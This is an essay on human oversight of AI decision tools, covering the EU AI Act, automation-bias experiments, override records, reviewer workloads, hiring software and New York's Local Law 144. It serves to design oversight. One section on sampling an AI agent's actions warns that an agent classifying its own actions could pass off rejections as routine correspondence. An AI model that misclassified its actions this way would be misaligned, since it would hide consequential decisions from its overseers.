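For instance, a limit of 60 files in a seven-hour shift would give a reviewer seven minutes for each. An auditor can check the log against that limit much more easily than they can judge whether support was "necessary".

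The checklist also calls for two or more people to review high-stakes decisions independently, and for a record of how often they disagree. Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification. The disagreement rate is useful even when nobody knows the right answer. If two recruiters disagree on a third of the applications they both review, their employer can't assume that an override by either of them is an improvement.

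None of this binds a bank or a recruiter, and the EDPS didn't design the checklist as a test of legal compliance. A national regulator could still borrow from it when deciding what Article 26 requires.

### Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 may be the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for requiring providers to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias without limiting the bias itself. They also think the Act puts too little weight on design and context as causes. A system isn't classed as high-risk just because it encourages people to agree with it, for example by making "accept" the default.

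The division of duties makes this worse. The provider is responsible for reviewers' awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where the provider doesn't set the caseload. Enforcement will also be difficult because a regulator often needs to know the right decision to prove that a reviewer relied too much on a system, and nobody may ever know whether rejecting a job applicant was right.

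The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues partly supports this criticism, because participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the other one, even though they knew which was which. Knowing that a machine is flawed isn't quite the same as knowing about one's own bias, but the result gives little reason to expect much from an on-screen warning. Warnings could even do harm, since a reminder not to trust the machine might have encouraged the second reviewer in the first example to override correct recommendations even more often.

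The Act does more to regulate design than the criticism may suggest. Article 14 requires a suitable interface and effective oversight, and a regulator could find that a screen with "accept" as the default fails both requirements. The Act could also affect working conditions, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions said that nobody should review more than 40 applications an hour, exceeding the limit would breach Article 26. But providers sell these tools largely by promising to save staff time, so few will volunteer a strict limit. The oversight standard could require them to state a limit and show the tests behind it.

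Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be held accountable. Referring to the latest research would be better than writing today's findings into law, though a small provider would need the research translated into specific tests.

AESIA suggests one such test, a "forced error" mode that resembles the planted threats in X-ray screening. The provider builds it into the system, and the deployer uses it in training. For example, the software might propose an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to identify and correct it. AESIA would confine this to test environments, because a planted error in live use could harm a patient. Staff may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the results will probably overstate how well they catch errors in normal work. A deployer will still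 learn more from running the test than from only teaching staff about automation bias.

### The case for a general rule

A general rule is most valuable in sectors with no regulator of their own for this kind of decision. Separate oversight laws for recruiters, universities and landlords would take many years to pass, and some never would. Regulation 2026/1744 also notes that bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency are risks of AI systems themselves, whichever industry uses them.

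The rule also helps small buyers. A recruitment agency has little power to make a large software company provide a log or an override function. Under the Act, the company must supply both with every high-risk system it sells, and once it has built them for one customer, providing them to others costs little extra.

These arguments are strong for software features, which can be much the same in a bank and a recruitment agency, but weaker for staffing. A radiologist, a loan officer and a recruiter need different knowledge and different amounts of time, so a single figure for all of them would be wrong for most. The Commission could deal with this without a separate law for each sector by adding worked examples for lending, recruitment and education to its guidelines on Article 26, each with realistic workloads and a sample override record.

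## What a new sector needs first: the example of hiring software

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require employers that use high-risk hiring software to assign competent people to oversee it. Recruiters need no licence, so no professional body can expel them from the profession, and they have no dedicated regulator of the kind that supervises banks and airlines. Hiring is therefore a good example for examining what a sector needs before a named accountable person or an override record can be useful.

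### The eight cases compared

| Case | Who answers by name | What is on record | Who reads it | Sanction | Evidence of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | A senior manager whom the regulator approves (UK) | Departures from credit scores, with reason codes | Lenders and US bank examiners | Fine or ban for the manager; penalties for the lender | Weak: opinion surveys and few cases |
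| Medicine | Top management; a clinical safety officer signs the safety case | Hazard logs; drug warnings that doctors accepted or dismissed | Hospital committees and researchers | Professional discipline, in principle | Good for improving warnings; most NHS software has no documented safety case |
| Professional sign-off | The lawyer or reviewing doctor | The signed document, rarely the software's output | Judges and opponents; almost nobody for insurance denials | Costs, suspension or loss of licence | Fewer invented citations in 2026, cause unclear |
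| Courts and child protection | The judge or screener, who seldom has to explain an override | Score, decision and often the outcome | Academics with permission | Usually none | Strong on the quality of overrides |
| Government | A senior official (Canada, Australia) | Varies; Poland counted changed profiles | Mostly the agency itself | Internal discipline | Very little |
| Self-driving cars | The company; in Britain also a nominated individual, once the law takes effect | Failures, stops, hard braking and crashes | The state regulator and the press | Limits on permits, or their loss | Old counts misled readers; permit limits changed what companies did |
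| Aviation | An accountable manager who controls the budget | Flight recorders and protected reports | Airlines, authorities and independent investigators | Loss of the airline's certificate | Protection raised reporting; nobody has isolated the manager's effect |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, to a regulator; the deployer assigns an overseer | Automatic logs, which may omit the human's decision | The deployer, and authorities on request | Fine for the organisation | None until the duties start |

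The best evidence about overrides comes from the courts, where judges rarely have to answer for them. UK finance has the most developed system for holding individuals accountable, but nobody has shown that it reduced misconduct. A sector could copy the strictest accountability rules available and never learn whether they worked.

### Six possible preconditions

Hiring can start without the power to bar people from an occupation, although that power gives a rule force. An Ontario lawyer lost her licence for six months, and UK regulators banned a former chief executive of Barclays. But holding licences didn't stop Cigna's doctors from signing denials at 1.2 seconds each, and hospitals cut back useless drug warnings without threatening anyone's licence. Professional experience doesn't prevent automation bias either. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment, very experienced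 radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI suggestion was wrong, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Authority and a budget are harder to do without. An airline's accountable manager can pay for more inspectors, whereas some Polish clerks' managers forbade overrides. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writing on AI oversight often doesn't specify which person reviews the output, what evidence they see, or what authority they have to overrule it. The authority doesn't have to belong to one person, since a hospital committee can switch off a bad warning. Authority and a budget are also not enough by themselves. Boeing's executives had plenty of both, but some of the staff who certified the 737 MAX were afraid to report pressure.

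Lack of time undermined the human check at Cigna, in Poland's job centres and in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Two other examples suggest that reviewers don't always need more time. A lawyer can confirm in two minutes that a court case exists, and about 10% of the bail judges beat the algorithm despite hearings of less than five minutes. The time a reviewer needs depends on the task, so each sector has to measure it.

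Outcome data let Boston researchers see that doctors were usually wrong to dismiss kidney warnings and usually right to dismiss allergy warnings. Poland had an override rate but no outcome data, so nobody knew how many profiles the clerks should have changed. Some checks don't need outcome data. For example, US bank examiners look for unequal treatment by comparing applicants with similar scores, and an employer could do the same from the first week.

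Air traffic controllers in Denmark filed about 60 times as many reports once the law protected those who reported honestly. Such protection matters less when a machine writes the record, as with flight recorders. In an override log, software can store the decision, but the recruiter has to supply the reason. If recruiters aren't protected, employers should expect the log to record decisions accurately but to contain reasons that recruiters wrote to defend themselves.

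Outsiders caught the lawyers' invented cases, and it took journalists to reveal how Cigna's doctors worked. But an outsider isn't always essential, since hospital committees read their own logs and fixed the warnings. Outside readers can also mislead, as when they turned California's disengagement reports into a misleading ranking. A reader needs the power to change something, and independence matters most when the record could embarrass whoever keeps it. Few countries have readers with both power and independence. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) counted independent oversight bodies in only 28 of 135 countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI models in those jurisdictions can act on what they find.

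Every sector seems to need authority, enough time, and someone who reads the records and can act on them. Outcome data, protected reporting and the power to bar people each help a great deal in some sectors, but others manage without them.

### Whether accountable reviewers check more

A sector with no licensing might hope to make reviewers careful just by telling them they are accountable. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether this works, mostly in simulated cockpits.

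Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured how often people make mistakes when a computer aid fails. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events on their instruments. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Even so, the group with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because the aid was usually right.

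Her group also tried accountability as a remedy. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less of the bias among people who felt accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, made some professional pilots accountable, but their performance did not improve significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

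Later results with students were more encouraging. In a flight simulation study that Skitka and two colleagues published in 2000, holding students accountable for accuracy or overall performance reduced automation bias. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. They made more mistakes with an automated aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but accountability eliminated this difference.

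The experiment closest to recruitment found no such benefit. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants and made three deliberate errors per job, such as failing to recognise an academic title. The researchers told one group that the law obliged them to verify the ratings and that they would have to justify their choices. Members of this group felt more responsible, but they didn't check more or choose better than the control group.

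A different group received a warning that the system could make errors. For the first job, they opened about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. They did not choose significantly better applicants either, perhaps because the task was too easy. Every group picked more than four of the five right people. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) also found that stressing responsibility made no difference, but this is weak confirmation because many of the same researchers worked on both studies.

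Accountability can also encourage people to agree with the machine. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out that people who must answer to someone may choose what they expect that person to prefer. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* suggests that doctors who worry about defending a decision may defer more to software. Kentucky's judges also seem to have used the state's recommendation to protect themselves from blame.

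Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation looks more promising. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found this effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. However, *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that people prefer and trust designs that don't make them decide first.

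These experiments all put pressure on the person at the screen. They don't test what happens when a company names the manager who sets the workload, as banks and airlines do.

### What ten minutes a case requires

If a careful review takes ten minutes, 1,000 cases a week need about 167 hours of work and 5,000 need about 833. If each reviewer spends 30 hours a week on reviews and the rest on breaks, training and meetings, the employer would need six reviewers for 1,000 cases and 28 for 5,000.

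An employer that assigns two reviewers regardless of the number of cases has 60 hours of review time a week. That allows 3.6 minutes per case for 1,000 cases and 43 seconds for 5,000. The employer can do this calculation before it buys the software. A regulator could do it too if employers had to report their weekly cases and reviewer hours.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline answers or on the system's known weaknesses.

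Concentrating on borderline cases makes sense in hiring too, because a recruiter's judgement is most likely to change the result there. But recruiters who read only those files would miss strong candidates with very low scores. With 60 hours a week, two reviewers could read 240 borderline files and 120 that the employer picks at random from the rejections. If the software wrongly rejected 2% of applicants, the reviewers would find about ten such errors a month in the random files.

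### Sampling the work of AI agents

An AI agent may act too often for anyone to review each case, and then the employer has to decide which actions need approval beforehand. Suppose a recruitment agent takes 20,000 actions a week:

| Action | Number per week | Human check | Reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedules interviews and answers routine questions | 19,000 | Random 0.5%, afterwards | 95 |
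| Rejects applicants | 950 | Random 10%, before the emails go out | 95 |
| Makes or withdraws an offer | 50 | Approval of every case | 50 |

The 240 reviews would take 40 hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes humans "in the loop", who approve each decision, from humans "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall performance. This employer would have people in the loop for offers and over the loop for scheduling. Holding each batch of rejections for two days would let reviewers correct an error before the rejection reaches the applicant.

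If the agent wrongly rejects five of the 950 applicants, a 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them in a given week, and about an 88% chance over four weeks. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so a reviewer who finds that the agent misread one applicant's foreign degree, for example, should search the whole log for others with that degree.

The employer should assign actions to these tiers in the software that controls the agent's permissions. An agent that classified its own actions could treat a rejection as routine correspondence.

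Reviewers also need to see that their work matters. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who each reviewed at least five student conversations with an AI assistant every week. Over three months, the tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback changed anything. The lecturer used it to update the assistant only once. An employer could avoid this doubt by sending reviewers a short monthly note on what it changed because of their findings.

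### When managers overrule a hiring test

The most useful evidence on overrides in hiring comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which studied what happened when 15 firms introduced an online test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

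People hired after firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer. This helped the firms because they paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days.

The data did not include a log of overrides, so the researchers inferred them. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They then divided the total by the largest number possible. For example, if 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants compete for four jobs and the manager hires three greens and a yellow, she has hired the yellow over seven greens, which counts as seven exceptions. Hiring four reds would have produced the maximum of 60 (4 × 15), so her exception rate is 7 ÷ 60, or about 12%. The average across all the pools was 22%.

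Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate, or about 10 percentage points, was associated with stays 6% to 7% shorter. The researchers found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, which could have made up for the shorter stays.

The data don't show job offers, so a manager might have hired a yellow applicant only because every green one turned the job down. But the result also held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. The researchers then compared applicants whom managers first passed over and later hired with those hired ahead of them. This partly solves the selective-labels problem, because it shows how long some passed-over applicants stayed once hired. Yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12% longer than the red applicant, and green applicants about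 14% longer. When a green applicant was passed over for a yellow one, the difference was only 4%, which is too uncertain to rely on.

These managers filled simple jobs without teamwork and generally did not supervise the people they hired, so their results do not show that every employer should discourage overrides. How long a hire stays is also an incomplete measure of a good hiring decision. Software that predicts who will stay may give lower scores to applicants who are more likely to leave because of illness or caring duties, and a recruiter may be right to correct that even if average tenure falls.

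Research outside hiring is also mixed. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank. The experiment did not confirm the fear that bankers with the final say would override AI inefficiently. In *Putting a human in the loop*, by contrast, letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendation made them more willing to use it but less accurate.

If the software is biased, recruiters probably override it too rarely. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that participants showed little bias when they chose between applicants unaided, but followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) adds that recommendations could influence even people who considered them poor or unimportant. Capping all overrides would make this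 problem worse. Employers would do better to record the reason for each override and learn which reasons lead to good hires.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

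The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't require the employer to fix or drop the tool.

The law requires neither a named accountable person nor an override record, and an audit can be limited to the tool's output. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, the tool recommends 40 men and 30 women, and recruiters interview 20 of those men and 9 of those women. The ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.45 (9% ÷ 20%), but the published audit may still show 0.75, the ratio for the tool's recommendations (30% ÷ 40%).

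Putting a human in charge may even take a tool outside the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that the law doesn't apply on the grounds that its recruiters consider the score among many other factors. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had published an audit, but they could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An override log would help, because an employer whose recruiters agreed with the tool in 99% of cases would find it harder to claim that the score was only one factor among many.

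Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the department. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

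A complaint-based system could hardly have worked, because a candidate who receives no notice doesn't know that the employer used a tool. The city could instead require every large employer to file an annual statement on whether it uses hiring software covered by the law. If a senior manager had to sign the statement, deciding that the law didn't apply would carry some personal risk for that manager.

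### A named role and a record for a mid-sized employer

Suppose a company with 800 staff receives 12,000 applications a year, or about 230 a week. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 38 hours a week, more than one reviewer's full workload. The company buys software that scores applicants and recommends whom to interview.

A company that uses hiring software should name its human resources director as the accountable person, because she can change how recruiters work. A one-page statement from the chief executive would give her the power to stop the software, limit the number of files per day and pay for an outside audit. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) found little evidence that any one way of assigning responsibility for AI works best, so her powers matter more than her title. BSI sells training and standards services, so it has no obvious interest in playing down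 the value of a formal structure.

The company should name the accountable person before anything goes wrong, because people assign blame unpredictably afterwards. In the bank-loan scenarios that Nyilasy and colleagues tested, people blamed a human more when that person's teammate was an AI. But in scenarios that included hiring, *The algorithm let them do it, the algorithm helped them do it* found that AI advice reduced the responsibility people assigned to a biased decision-maker, much as human advice did.

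One entry in the company's override record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Software version | 4.2 |
| Output shown | 41 out of 100, "do not interview" |
| First opinion, before seeing the score | Interview |
| Final decision | Interview |
| Reviewer and time | Reviewer 7, opened 10:02, decided 10:11 |
| Reason | Software did not recognise a foreign degree |
| Later result | Hired, still employed after 12 months |

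The software should store its original output. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), drawing on a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, reports that employees rarely pass on AI outputs unchanged, so a recruiter's summary would be unreliable. The company could also ask recruiters for a first opinion on a random 10% of files, which would take little time.

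Recording agreement with the software should take as much effort as recording an override. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. The company should also write down which reasons justify an override and review the results regularly, as ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) recommends for lenders.

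The company can do much of this without a new law, but each of the six preconditions is only partly in place:

| Precondition | What the company can do now | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to bar | Dismiss a careless recruiter or HR director | Nothing stops the next employer from hiring them for the same work |
| Authority and budget | Put the HR director's powers in writing | No regulator checks that they are real |
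| Time | Limit each reviewer to 40 files a day | No rule prevents a competitor from allowing 400 |
| Outcomes | Track how long new staff stay and how well they work | Results for people it rejected |
| Honest reports | Promise not to punish recruiters who report their own mistakes | The promise doesn't bind a court or a later manager |
| Outside reader | Pay an auditor to sample the log | No public body reads such logs routinely |

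The company could partly fill the gap in its outcome data by interviewing 20 randomly chosen low-scoring applicants each quarter and hiring any who do well. Finding an outside reader is harder. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the University of Washington study, says privacy concerns make access to real hiring data "almost impossible". Regulators could arrange for approved researchers to analyse employers' logs, as Allegheny County did with its child-protection records.

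### Building a profession where none exists

Licensing every recruiter would be slow and probably excessive, since many managers hire only a few people a year. Creating a profession for the people who audit the software may be more realistic.

The UK government chose this approach in September 2025, when it published a roadmap for AI assurance, which means testing AI systems and reporting whether they are trustworthy. It planned to bring together professional bodies and other organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills assurance professionals need. Certification or registration could follow. A voluntary register would help employers choose an auditor, but an auditor removed from it could keep working. Removal would matter much more if laws such as New York's accepted audits only from registered auditors.

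British companies had to have an annual audit from 1900, but the law did not generally reserve audits for members of recognised professional bodies until the late 1940s. By then the bodies had decades of practice in training and disciplining members. AI assurance may develop faster, but a government that reserved the work immediately would have few experienced auditors to choose from.

Illinois is starting by creating demand for audits. Its new law is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. Few companies are large enough to need one, so the law will support a small number of specialist auditors and won't reach a typical maker of hiring software. It will still give those auditors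 regular work and a chance to develop common methods. Auditors whose clients choose and pay them have a reason to be lenient, so a professional body would also need to inspect a sample of finished audits.

A professional exam should test whether candidates can both catch AI errors and leave correct output alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of working with AI must score these two skills together. Suppose an exam contains 50 hiring recommendations, 10 of them wrong. A candidate who rejects all 50 catches every error but also rejects 40 good ones. The paper adds that candidates must know which decisions are theirs to make. This requirement would suit recruiters who share a decision with a department head.

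Some fields can ask named people to show that they understand their work without requiring a licence. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require a video of an author explaining each paper for its 2027 edition. The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their names. Submissions still roughly doubled, from about 800 at previous editions to 1,665 on the public list in November 2026. It is not yet known whether authors understand their papers better.

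Live questions would be a stronger test, because an author could rehearse a script that AI wrote. An auditor of hiring software could pick five decisions at random and ask the recruiter to explain each one with the file open but the score hidden. At ten minutes each, this would take less than an hour. The auditor could then ask the HR director how often the software is wrong, for whom, and what she changed after the last review.
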